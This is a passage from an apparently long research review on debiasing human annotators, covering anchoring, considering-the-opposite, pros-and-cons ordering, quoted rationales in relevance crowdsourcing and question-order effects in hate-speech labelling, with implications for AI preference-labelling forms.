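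Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, explain anchoring by what people have in mind when they answer. Someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 Marks checks whether 40,000 could be right, and so thinks of Mercedes and BMWs. Those cars are still in mind when the person estimates the average price, so the estimate comes out high. In earlier experiments, neither a prize for accuracy nor a warning about the anchor had reduced the effect. That makes sense if neither changes which facts come to mind. Thinking of reasons why the anchor is wrong should work better.

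### Sixty car experts and an old Opel

To test this, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent to 60 mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience, and asked whether the dent was worth fixing. He mentioned that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 Marks, or, to the other half of the experts, about 5,000. Each expert said whether that was too high or too low. Half of them then gave their own estimate straight away. With the other half, the experimenter first added that a friend thought the price was too high (or too low) and asked what spoke against it. The average estimates, from 15 experts in each cell, were:

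| Suggested price | Estimate straight away | Estimate after reasons against the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 Marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 Marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Difference | 1,043 | 347 |

Giving reasons against the suggested price cut its effect by two thirds. The high and low suggestions were 2,200 Marks apart. Immediate estimates differed by 47% of that gap, compared with 16% for estimates made after giving reasons. The experts could inspect the car in front of them, so their task was more like judging two texts on a screen than guessing about the United Nations.

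It's less clear that the estimates became more accurate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 Marks for a sale to a dealer and 4,500 for a purchase from one. Listing reasons brought both groups' average estimates closer to 3,300, but it moved the average of the group given the high suggestion further from 4,500.

The friend's opinion is also a problem, because an expert who hears that someone else finds the price too high has received a second opinion as well as a request for reasons. Mussweiler and colleagues consider a related worry, that the request merely made it polite to disagree with a customer. They reply that experts who gave more reasons against the high price also gave lower estimates, but the correlation was only −0.39 and fell short of conventional significance. There was no reliable correlation for the low price, which the experts found harder to argue against (they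 gave an average of 1.33 reasons, compared with 2.67 for the high price).

### Reasons against the anchor, or any reasons at all?

A second experiment, with 31 students and no friend, separated the direction of the reasons from the direction of the anchor. The students estimated the chance that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. Before each estimate they said whether the chance was above or below 20% or 80%, and the instructions described these numbers as random. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none. Here are the average estimates in standard deviations from the mean:

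| Anchor | No arguments | Arguments that it would happen | Arguments that it wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.89 | −0.26 |
| 20% | −0.39 | 0.12 | −0.67 |

Students' estimates moved in the direction of the arguments they wrote, in addition to the anchor's effect. With no arguments, the gap between estimates under the two anchors was 0.76. When students argued against their anchor, the gap reversed to −0.38 (−0.26 minus 0.12), and when they argued for it, the gap roughly doubled to 1.56. The correction therefore depended on the direction of the arguments, not the effort of writing them. Chapman and Johnson (1999), whose experiment Mussweiler and colleagues summarise, used the last two digits of people's social security numbers as an anchor for a US election forecast. Giving one reason against what the anchor implied removed the effect, while giving one reason for it did not.

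This is a problem for listing first, because its four boxes ask for points on both sides. If arguments add up, the points for and against will roughly cancel, and the anchor's effect will remain. Averaging the last two columns of the table gives a gap of 0.59, not much below the 0.76 without any list. A two-sided list would do better if the rater had already thought of the supporting points, because then only the opposing points would be new.

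In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten scored questions, people chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. For the next ten, they first wrote every reason they could find for and against each answer in a two-by-two table almost identical to the four boxes. This took about three minutes per question.

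Overconfidence, the gap between how sure people were and how often they were right, fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. Their share of correct answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, but that gain was not statistically significant. A preference label that records only A or B doesn't record confidence, so it would not reflect the drop in overconfidence. The drop would help more on scales that run from "much better" to "slightly better", if raters use "much better" to mean that they are sure. For accuracy alone, adding raters looks like a better use of rating time. If three independent people are each right 62.9% of the time, their majority answer is right 68.9% of the time, and three quick answers to a trivia question should take less than three minutes in total.

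Koriat and colleagues then asked 200 other people to choose an answer, write one or two reasons, and state their confidence, in that order. The calibration error in the table is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of right answers, so lower is better.

| Reasons written after choosing | Correct answers, without and with reasons | Overconfidence, without and with reasons | Calibration error, without and with reasons |
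|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting the choice | 62.4%, 62.2% | 9.8 points, 9.4 | 0.020, 0.018 |
| One against the choice | 63.8%, 65.3% | 7.4 points, 5.2 | 0.015, 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5%, 64.6% | 6.7 points, 5.7 | 0.012, 0.006 |

Only giving a reason against the choice significantly improved calibration. But calibration error fell by 0.006 both with contrary reasons and with two-sided ones (the bottom two rows of the table), so the usual summary that only contrary reasons work is too neat. Supporting reasons clearly did nothing, presumably because people had already thought of them. These results give more support than the Kohl experiment to the hope that a two-sided list helps.

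However, another 44 people did a short form of listing first, writing one reason in support of each answer before choosing, and their calibration didn't improve. They may have silently picked an answer before writing anything. When people wrote one reason for their answer and one against, the second was often just a qualification of the first ("though I'm not certain of this"), so a single box for drawbacks may collect very little. Even in the long lists, people wrote more reasons for than against (on average, 18.3 and 13.4 over the ten questions), and their choices followed the supporting reasons more closely than the contrary ones. Once they had chosen, their confidence was almost unrelated to how many contrary reasons they had written.

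Listing contrary reasons doesn't always help. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked some lawyers to think of reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case, and their predictions were no better calibrated than other lawyers'. Paid raters, though, usually lack a lawyer's stake in the outcome.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), who named "considering the opposite", tested a more pointed instruction. They had supporters and opponents of the death penalty evaluate research about whether it deters murder. People tend to find more flaws in research that contradicts their views. Asking participants whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite reduced this bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had a similar result.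 A version for raters might be "would you mind this fault if it were in the other answer?" It takes no writing, and it would suit the rice example, where a rater who forgives the friendly answer for omitting the toxin could ask whether they would forgive the curt one for the same omission.

### Pros first or cons first

The order of the boxes may matter as well as their content. According to query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007), people judge what something is worth by asking themselves a series of questions and answering from memory. Answering an early question makes it harder to recall material for a later one, a known memory effect called output interference, so people recall more reasons for the side they consider first.

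They used the theory to explain why people who own a coffee mug typically demand at least twice as much for it as others would give up to get one. On this account, owners first consider reasons to keep the mug and then reasons to take the money, while people without a mug consider the money first. In one experiment, the researchers made participants list these considerations in a set order before naming a price. The usual price difference appeared when each group followed its natural order and disappeared when the groups swapped orders. In another experiment, changing only the order produced a similar difference between people who did not own the item.

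To see what this implies for a labelling form, suppose a rater notices 80% of the points on whichever side comes first and 50% on the other, and all points count equally. Let $\Delta P$ be how many more good points answer A has than answer B, and $\Delta C$ how many more bad points it has. A's lead over B is then

$$\text{pros first: } 0.8\,\Delta P - 0.5\,\Delta C \qquad \text{cons first: } 0.5\,\Delta P - 0.8\,\Delta C$$

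If both answers have the same number of good points and the same number of bad points, neither leads under either order. But suppose A is long and ambitious, with five good points and five bad, while B is short and safe, with one of each. Asking for good points first puts A ahead by 1.2, and asking for bad points first puts B ahead by 1.2. A project that always asks for good points first could therefore teach its reward model to prefer answers with many good and many bad points, even if every rater is careful.

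A form that collects the whole case for A and then the whole case for B has a different fault. The case for A includes B's weaknesses, so if each answer has five good points and five bad ones, each case has ten points, and A wins by 3 ($0.8 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 10$) just because its case came first.

Shuffling the order of the boxes for each rater would turn either bias into noise. A project could also copy the mug experiment more closely by asking raters for a provisional choice and then for the other answer's strengths, though they may feel committed to their first choice. The 80% and 50% figures are invented, and the real difference is probably smaller for raters, because they can reread both answers instead of relying on memory.

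### Ten reasons are not better than two

If contrary reasons help, more of them might seem to help more. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, reported the opposite. Their students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who know how such a story ended usually think they would have seen it coming, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Some students learned who had won and then listed two or ten ways the other side could have won. In the second of two experiments, with 79 students, they estimated what chance they would have given the winner beforehand:

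| Condition | Average chance given to the winner |
|---|---|
| Didn't learn the outcome (chance for one named side) | 48% |
| Learned the outcome, no list | 58% |
| Learned the outcome, two alternatives | 54% |
| Learned the outcome, ten alternatives | 68% |

Students in the last group found their task hard and wrote 8.8 alternatives on average. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that there weren't many ways the war could have gone differently. By the same logic, a rater who has to find ten faults in a favourite answer and gets stuck after three may conclude that the answer is very good. The two-item list didn't clearly help either, since its 54% didn't differ significantly from the 58% without a list.

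This explanation depends on the ease-of-retrieval effect, in which people judge by how easily examples come to mind as well as by what the examples are. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, of which the feeling of ease accounted for a third to a half. But the Replication Index blog post *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalysed their data, giving larger samples more weight and correcting for unpublished failures, and got an average effect near zero. It also collected 128 published tests, of which 83% were significant. From the strength of those results, it estimated that only about 8% of all the tests researchers had run would be significant. It also cites a failed replication with 1,323 people.

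In *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) ran an experiment closer to a labelling task. They varied how many reasons 343 people gave for identifying someone as a culprit, and found no effect on confidence. They also failed to replicate the original ease-of-retrieval finding with 661 people. In three of their four studies, people who had to produce more found the task harder, but their judgments didn't change. In *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm also found that the task got harder but judgments didn't change, in two preregistered experiments with 392 people.

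Another reason for caution about the Gurkha result is that Sanna left the University of Michigan after another scientist found some of his data statistically implausible, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*. That doesn't show a problem with the 2002 data, but the finding needs an independent replication before anyone bases a form on it.

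A high quota is still a bad idea because it encourages padding. Koriat's volunteers, who were told to write everything they could think of, averaged 3.2 reasons per question across all four boxes. Requiring ten per box would mostly produce filler, which does harm if raters count points. Asking for one real point against each answer, with room for more, is closer to what people can supply.

### The answer read first and the label already filled in

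For a rater comparing two AI answers, the obvious anchor is the first answer, but its effect seems small. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters favoured the second answer by 5.1%, possibly in part because stronger models wrote more of the second answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examined human choices between answers in random order and found that the second answer won almost exactly half the time.

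Order effects can cancel out and leave an even split. The direction-of-comparison effect would do this if it favoured the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. Repeating pairs with the answers swapped is a better check. *PARIKSHA* (2024) did this for a tenth of its comparisons, and over 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same. With so little order bias to remove, it would be hard to justify asking raters for a list on that basis.

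Suggested labels have a much larger effect. Many projects now have an AI model label each item and ask people to check its work, so the annotator is like the mechanic hearing a price. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators marked topics in transcripts with or without a model's suggestions. Their annotations matched the model's 43.9% of the time without the suggestions and 71.5% with them. The paper concludes that the experts became anchored, but the rise alone doesn't show this, because good suggestions would also raise agreement by pointing out topics the experts had missed.

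*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared ways of presenting suggestions. Five annotators labelled each of 200 quotes with no suggestions, with a list of "suggested tags", with the same list described as coming from AI, or with the suggested labels already highlighted. Annotators tended to accept the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels.

Agreement between raters is a poor guide to whether they are anchored. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators who could see a model's emotion labels agreed with each other, and with the model, 70% to 80% of the time. The project then tried hiding the labels, but went back to showing them. Suppose five raters and the model are each right 70% of the time, and each rater accepts the model's label without thinking on half the items. Any two raters now agree 68.5% of the time instead of 58%, though each is still right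 70% of the time. The majority of the five is right only 75% of the time instead of 84%, because the raters more often make the same mistakes.

Listing reasons against the suggestion might reduce this, as it did with the Opel, but there don't seem to be any published experiments from 2024 to 2026 that tested it with annotators. A project could easily run one by suggesting A or B at random for each pair, having half the raters write one point against the suggestion before choosing, and comparing how often each group follows it. Because the suggestions are random, any tendency to follow them is anchoring, so the project wouldn't need gold labels. Real suggestions are better than random ones, so the project would also have to check whether arguing against a good suggestion makes labels worse. Mussweiler and colleagues warn that considering the opposite can make an accurate judgment less accurate.

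Hiding the suggested label until the rater has chosen is simpler than asking for a list of reasons, and it takes none of the rater's time. A list is more useful against the rater's own first impression, which no interface can hide. Unless the form records that impression first, it can't ask for reasons against it specifically, so it has to ask about both answers and rely on the rater to take seriously the boxes that go against the impression.

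## Web-page relevance: labels collected with and without reasons

Judging whether a web page answers someone's search is more like rating AI answers than pricing an Opel is. Several paid workers read the same text on a screen and each record a label, which can be checked against expert labels. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, used this task to compare ordinary labels with labels that workers had to support with a quotation.

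They took 700 web pages and 43 search topics from a 2009 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, whose assessors had already judged which pages were relevant. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read what the searcher wanted, opened a page and rated it on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". Five workers rated each page. In another version, five workers gave the same rating and also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. About 10% of the time, they typed a fixed sentence instead because the page's text hadn't helped them decide, for instance when the searcher wanted pictures. The researchers didn't screen the workers or plant test questions, and they paid five cents per page for either version.

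Here are the results with the ratings reduced to relevant or not relevant:

| Measure | Rating only | Rating and quotation |
|---|---|---|
| One worker's match with NIST | 65% | 80% |
| Match for a majority of five | 84% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The researchers ignored the text that workers quoted, so the gains came from asking for quotations. NIST had judged 54% of the pages relevant, so someone who always clicked "relevant" would have scored 54%. Workers who only rated pages scored 65%, and those who also quoted scored 80%. The times are for people who judged at least 20 pages, who were 8% of the workers but did about half of the work. Even they took longer at first when asked for quotations, but the difference disappeared with practice.

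The published figures are not quite consistent. If workers are individually right 65% of the time and agree as often as a kappa of 0.61 implies, they must often be wrong on the same pages. A majority of five could then be right on at most about 78% of pages, but the published figure is 84%. For the quotation task, the maximum is about 87% and the published figure is 92%. The researchers combined votes on the four-point scale before reducing them to two categories, but that doesn't seem to explain the discrepancy. The 15-point gain for individual workers seems more reliable. It also appears in the 43% of judgments that survived a later loss of data, where accuracy was roughly 63% without quotations and 78% with them.

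### Did the quotation come before the rating?

The written descriptions of the task don't make clear whether workers rated a page before or after giving their reasons. *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments* (McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues, 2017) comes closest, describing the ordinary task as extended "to also request a rationale" supporting the worker's decision. That wording suggests that the rating came first, or that both were on one form that workers could fill in in any order. In either case, anyone who had done one page knew that the next would need a quotation and could look for one while reading. The experiment therefore tests quoted rationales, and it can't show whether writing reasons before a choice works better than writing them afterwards.

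Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, who invented the method, were clearer about when annotators should mark their reasons. In 2007, they had annotators label film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the phrases that justified the label. Their instructions, which Kutlu and colleagues reproduce, told annotators to highlight phrases "as you notice them", so the marking happened during reading. They wanted to train a classifier on the highlighted phrases as well as the labels, and didn't examine whether highlighting changed the labels. Highlighting doubled the time per review, although the annotators were one of the three inventors and two students.

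Listing supporting reasons did not help Koriat's quiz-takers, who had probably already thought of them. A quotation also supports the worker's own rating, but a worker who has skimmed a web page may have no evidence yet and has to go back to find some.

The quotation requirement also works better for relevant pages than for irrelevant ones. A sentence about rescue dogs can show that a page is relevant to someone who wants to adopt a dog, but no quotation can show that the rest of a page is irrelevant. Workers who rated pages as irrelevant pasted in text about Adobe Flash Player, a programming error, placeholder Latin or "N/A". The researchers considered asking for quotations only with "relevant" ratings, but that would have made "not relevant" the quicker answer and tempted workers to choose it. A preference form that required more writing for one choice would have the same flaw. Kutlu and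 colleagues mention a later project, by Hasanain and colleagues, that gave assessors a menu of ready-made reasons for irrelevant pages.

### Five thousand more pages

A larger study that asked workers for quotations got less accurate labels. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgments of 4,991 pages from NIST's 2014 test. The majority label from five workers matched NIST's label on 80% of pages, compared with 92% in the earlier study. Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues analysed 3,984 of these judgments in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* and found that the average worker was right 65.8% of the time, about the same as workers who gave no quotations in the first experiment.

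Everyone in the larger study supplied quotations, so its results don't show that quotations failed to help. The study also used different topics with shorter descriptions, and its pages were chosen differently. But it does show that requiring quotations doesn't guarantee good labels, and that other features of a project can matter as much. In a side experiment on 370 pages, some workers switched between topics at random, as in the original study, while others stayed on one topic until its pages ran out. Majority accuracy was 67.3% with switching and 78.1% without. That 10.8-point gain is larger than the eight points quotations added to majority accuracy in the first experiment, and it requires no extra work from the workers.

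Errors in NIST's labels may explain part of the shortfall. Two of the researchers examined 200 pages where the crowd's majority and NIST disagreed, and they agreed with NIST on only 51.5% of them. The quotations helped them see why some of the crowd's labels were wrong. One topic asked for the website of the Wilson's Disease Association, and a worker had accepted a page that merely described the disease. Another worker had rated a page irrelevant to a search for Sun Tzu quotes, even though the passage the worker copied out was a Sun Tzu quote. Of the crowd judgments that the researchers agreed with, 27% appeared to be right by accident, which the labels alone would not have shown.

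### Closer reading, fewer cheats or different workers

Kutlu and colleagues suggest that experienced workers already find evidence when they judge a page, and that the quotation only makes this explicit. That would explain why asking for a quotation adds just two seconds, but not why it improves the labels. In the judgments that survived the data loss, experienced workers were right 63% of the time without quotations and 78.5% with them. Copying two or three sentences takes a few seconds, so these workers probably didn't read for longer. They may have spent less time skimming and more time looking for a passage that showed whether the page was relevant.

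Quotations might also deter cheats. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), who first reported the experiment in *Why Is That Relevant?*, argue that inventing a plausible quotation for a random answer takes at least as much effort as doing the task honestly, and that quotations are easy to check. Deterring cheats could, in principle, account for the entire gain. If half of the plain ratings came from people clicking at random and the other half were right 80% of the time, overall accuracy would be 65%, and removing the random clickers would raise it to 80%.

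But random clickers would agree with other workers only by chance. If half of the ratings were random, kappa would be about 0.09, far below the reported 0.61. A shortcut shared by many workers, such as clicking "relevant" whenever the search words appear on the page, would better explain the agreement. Survey researchers call saving effort this way "satisficing." Having to find whole sentences that support the rating could disrupt the shortcut, though nobody recorded how these workers decided.

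Some people still cheated in the larger study, where 2,878 judgments (11.5%) came with a quotation from a page other than the one being judged. A computer can find these by checking whether the quoted text appears on the right page, so quotations help catch cheats even where they don't deter them. A computer can't check a list in the rater's own words as easily.

The remaining possibility is that careless workers avoided the quotation task. It looked like more work for the same five cents, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have skipped it, abandoned it or rushed. Experienced workers did a similar share of both tasks (78% of the quotation judgments and 75% of the plain ratings), and inexperienced workers also improved, from 61.5% to 74.7%. Experience is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but careless workers, experienced or not, could still have avoided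 the quotation task.

A pilot study collected eight judgments per page for each version on 70 pages, paying ten cents for a rating with a quotation and five for a rating alone. It showed essentially the same trends as the main study, so low pay for the extra work probably didn't produce them. But double pay might attract more careful people. A better test would assign workers at random after they had accepted the job, count how many quit under each version, and have some workers do both.

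This question matters to AI developers because many use trained raters under contract, who are easier to supervise than anonymous workers and can't switch to another task when a form looks tedious. If asking for quotations works mainly by driving careless raters away, a developer with a stable team should expect a gain much smaller than 15 points. More of the gain should carry over if it works by making raters look for evidence, at least for questions that a passage in the answer can settle.

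### Dropping the judge whose quotation matches nobody else's

When several people quote the same passage, they have probably found the important part of the page. McDonnell and colleagues used this idea to remove outliers before the vote. A program compares every pair of quotations for a page and scores their similarity from 0 to 1, based on how many characters they share in the same order. It rounds the highest score down to the nearest tenth to set a threshold, then drops every worker whose quotation doesn't score at least that high against somebody else's. For example, if the two closest quotations score 0.74, the threshold is 0.7.

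In the first experiment, the filter raised majority accuracy from 92% to 96%. A simpler version, which always kept the three judgments with the best-matching quotations, reached 93%. In the larger study, the filter lowered majority accuracy from 79.9% to 77.9%. Accuracy fell further, from 79.8% to 74.9%, with a voting method that gives more weight to workers who seem reliable.

Kutlu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. One possible cause is the fixed sentence that workers typed when a page's text didn't help. If two workers type it, their answers match perfectly and the threshold rises to 1, so the filter drops anyone who chose their own quote from the page. Two workers who lazily copy the page's opening lines would have a similar effect.

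The filter is even riskier for preference labels. Suppose four raters choose the friendly rice answer and quote its statement that the rice will be fine once it steams. A fifth chooses the curt answer and quotes its sentence about the toxin. The filter would discard the fifth rater, the only one who noticed the toxin, which was the important consideration.

A quotation can also help another person check the label. In a third version of the task, a worker rated a page and supplied a quotation. Reviewers then saw both, decided whether to keep the rating, and explained why. One worker rated a page "definitely not relevant" to dog adoption but quoted its appeal for people to give the dogs a home, and the reviewer corrected the rating. Accuracy was 85% with one reviewer and 96% with four. Overall, the review stage fixed 82% of the first workers' errors and added no new ones.

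This is encouraging, because people who see a suggested label often just accept it. The quotation gave reviewers something to test the label against, and they had to write an explanation even when they agreed. The experiment didn't include reviewers who saw the label alone or who didn't have to write an explanation, so we can't tell from it whether the quotation or the explanation helped.

### Reasons in the worker's own words

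Raters writing free text can mention something the page leaves out, appeal to a rule or compare two texts, which they can't do with a quotation alone. This is why some workers in the quotation experiments asked for a comment box. But free text is harder to check. Omar Alonso, an early adviser on crowdsourced relevance labels, found that when comments were compulsory, workers wrote a lot of unhelpful text that was difficult to filter out automatically.

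The results for labels are also weaker. In 2017, Chang and colleagues had workers label images, justify their labels where they disagreed with others, and then review the others' explanations. According to Kutlu and colleagues, asking for justifications without the later steps didn't make the crowd more accurate. These workers had already chosen a label, so the result applies to reasons given after labeling.

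Drapeau and colleagues went further in 2016 with MicroTalk. Workers decided what a sentence implied under a set of guidelines, justified their answer, read someone else's argument for the opposite answer, and could then change their mind. Kutlu and colleagues report that this procedure generally made the crowd more accurate, but that spending the same money on more plain labels worked better because the justifications cost so much.

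That verdict is about cost, and it may depend on how a project combines its labels. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) note in *Cicero* that MicroTalk brought substantial further gains when combined with a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability. MicroTalk's designers also suggested keeping only workers who wrote complex justifications. When Chen and colleagues tried this in a pilot, it had little effect and left them with far fewer workers.

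Their own system, Cicero, pairs workers who disagree and has them argue in a live chat. Each worker first answers alone and may write a justification, which then opens the discussion. Either worker can end the chat when they agree or see no prospect of agreeing. Cicero was tested on the kind of sentence task that MicroTalk used, where a worker might decide whether a text supports the claim that someone lived in a certain place. Arguing raised individual accuracy on this task by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for reading one prewritten counterargument. On a word-association task with many possible answers, Cicero raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%.

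Most of the effect here seems to come from other people's reasons. A worker in Cicero has to respond to objections from someone who believes a different answer. A rater who fills in four boxes alone may leave out the objection that would have changed the label. Cicero and MicroTalk therefore test whether it helps to give raters considerations from other people, not whether it helps to have raters list their own first.

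These tasks also had rules that workers could cite. In early pilots, Chen and colleagues noticed that arguments were more persuasive when they referred to the guidelines, so they rewrote the guidelines as five short, named rules. They also made workers pass a training quiz before joining. Someone comparing the tone of two AI answers often has no rule to appeal to, so the more confident person could win a live argument. Live arguments would also be expensive, because both raters must be online at once and one may have to wait for the other.

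### One quoted label or several plain ones

The times and accuracies from the first experiment allow a rough budget comparison. Suppose plain labels take 27 seconds and are right 65% of the time, and that workers make their mistakes independently:

| Labels collected for one page | Total time | Chance of the right result |
|---|---|---|
| One with a quotation | 29 seconds | 80% |
| One plain | 27 seconds | 65% |
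| Majority of three plain | 81 seconds | 72% |
| Majority of five plain | 135 seconds | 76% |
| Majority of seven plain | 189 seconds | 80% |

A quoted label would be the better choice even if it took almost three minutes. With the reported 84% for a majority of five, the advantage is smaller, and five plain labels do better than one quoted label. But five plain labels take 135 seconds, enough time to collect more than four quoted labels. Quotations would still be worthwhile if they doubled the time per label, as they did for the film reviews, because two plain labels are no better than one. When the two disagree, the project has to choose between them at random.

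By the same calculation, a slower method with a smaller benefit is worse than collecting more plain labels, which may be why MicroTalk's justifications did worse. If a list for a web page took three minutes, as Koriat's did, a single worker who wrote one would have to be right nearly 80% of the time to match the plain labels that could be collected in the same time.

Majority voting helps less when workers make the same mistakes. If a tempting shortcut leaves workers right only 20% of the time on a quarter of pages, and they are right 80% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is still 65%. But a majority of seven is right only 73% of the time, and adding more workers can never raise that above 75%, because the majority almost always gets the pages with the shortcut wrong. A single quoted label that is right 80% of the time would then be more accurate than a majority vote of any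 number of plain ones.

There may also be easier ways to make people look for evidence. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hosseini and colleagues in which workers typed only the first word of the sentence that confirmed or refuted a page's relevance. With three judgments combined, accuracy was 82%, compared with 75% for a simpler form. The form that asked for the word also had an extra test question and advertised each topic to attract interested workers, so typing the word may account for little of the difference.

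### Better labels in less time

Quotations may improve labels by making people more careful, but giving people more time does not necessarily help. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had workers on another crowdsourcing platform judge pages under various time limits or with no limit, and compared the results with expert judgments. Time limits improved the labels, and the best ones came from workers who had 25 to 30 seconds per page.

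This agrees surprisingly well with the quotation experiment, where experienced workers averaged 27 and 29 seconds without a time limit. About half a minute seems to be enough to judge a page's relevance, and how workers use that time matters more than having extra. A limit may keep them from getting distracted, while asking for a quotation gives them something to look for. Tight deadlines can also make workers agree for superficial reasons, but that alone wouldn't bring their labels closer to the experts'.

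A half-minute limit is unlikely to suit comparisons of AI answers. Someone checking a page for relevance can stop at the first good passage, but a rater comparing answers has to read both and may need to notice what one omits. Raters already tend to stop before the end of the answer they reject, and a short limit would encourage that. It would also leave no time to fill in four boxes. A project that needs both speed and evidence could ask raters to quote one sentence from each answer, and set a time limit only after timing careful raters as they read both.

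## Hate-speech labels: question order, fatigue and shortcuts

Adding a question to a labelling form can change the labels even if answering it takes one click. Much of the evidence comes from research on hate speech. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 people in the US to label 3,000 tweets and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts of the same form. Every layout asked whether a tweet contained hate speech (language that expresses hatred of a group or demeans its members) and whether it contained offensive language (language that offends but falls short of hate speech). A tweet could contain both. Three people judged each tweet in each layout.

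The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, on each set of labels. They tested each model on unseen tweets, using labels from all five layouts. The accuracy figures average a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it, so guessing scores 50%.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
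| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Each tweet: offensive, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive for all | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| Offensive for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The one-screen form is probably the most common because it needs the fewest clicks, and it produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both categories together may have made them focus on how they differ. Giving each question its own screen raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by about seven points.

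The models' accuracy differed by up to three points, and no layout was best for both labels. There were no gold labels, so we can't tell which labels were right. The test measured how well a model predicted other annotators' labels. Four fifths of those labels came from forms with separate screens, which put the one-screen form at a disadvantage. Still, choosing a layout for convenience would have changed the resulting model.

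### How much of the order effect is about order?

In an earlier experiment, *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) tested several labelling forms. The results seemed to show that the order of the questions about hate speech and offensive language matters a great deal. Kern and colleagues report that people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it came second.

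However, annotators didn't always see the second question, according to *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), a presentation of the study of 1,007 annotators and 20 tweets. When the form asked about hate speech first, it asked about offensive language only after a "no", so annotators could skip the second question by calling a tweet hate speech. When it asked about offensive language first, it asked about hate speech only after a "yes", so they could skip the second question by calling the tweet inoffensive. Anyone who wanted to finish quickly would have raised the hate-speech share on the first form and lowered it on the second.

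The totals fit this explanation. Raters labeled 82.0% of tweets hateful or offensive on the first form and 81.3% on a one-screen form, but only 73.1% on the second form, where answering "no" ended the item.

In the later experiment everyone answered both questions, and the gap shrank to 1.4 points (29.6% against 28.2%). The paper reports this gap as significant, but with about 9,000 labels per layout, it is only about twice its standard error. The two experiments used different sets of tweets, so their gaps aren't strictly comparable. Even so, much of the original seven-point gap probably came from the conditional questions and not from order alone.

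The difference would matter for a reward model. In the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta$ at 1, a kind of answer that wins 46.6% of its comparisons instead of 39.3% gains 0.30 in reward over its rivals. A rise from 28.2% to 29.6% adds only 0.07. Collecting more labels wouldn't remove either shift if every rater gets the same earlier question. Projects can usually deal with order effects by shuffling the questions, but raters who list considerations after choosing are giving reasons for a choice they have already made. A project could instead leave the list out for a random group of raters and check whether, say, long or cautious answers win more often among the raters who write one.

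Earlier items can also affect a label. In the 2022 study, annotators called a set of moderately hateful tweets hate speech 51% of the time when they had just seen less hateful ones, and 33% of the time when they had just seen more hateful ones. A rater who has written down a dangerous error in one pair of AI answers may be more forgiving of a small error in the next.

AI labellers are even more sensitive than humans to the form of the task. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets using 12 versions of the task. The share of tweets with a given label typically varied by 5.6 or 5.7 points between versions, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 points between the five layouts used with human labellers. Asking a model how confident it was raised the share labelled offensive by 2.3 points and lowered the share labelled hate speech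 by 1.0.

### Answers that save work

To answer a survey question carefully, a person has to understand it, recall relevant information, combine that into a judgment and match the judgment to one of the options. Satisficing means cutting these steps short and giving an answer that is good enough. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) describes milder and more serious forms, such as picking the first reasonable option without reading the rest, or choosing the same option for every question. In the most deliberate form, which survey researchers call motivated misreporting, people avoid follow-up questions by giving answers they know are wrong.

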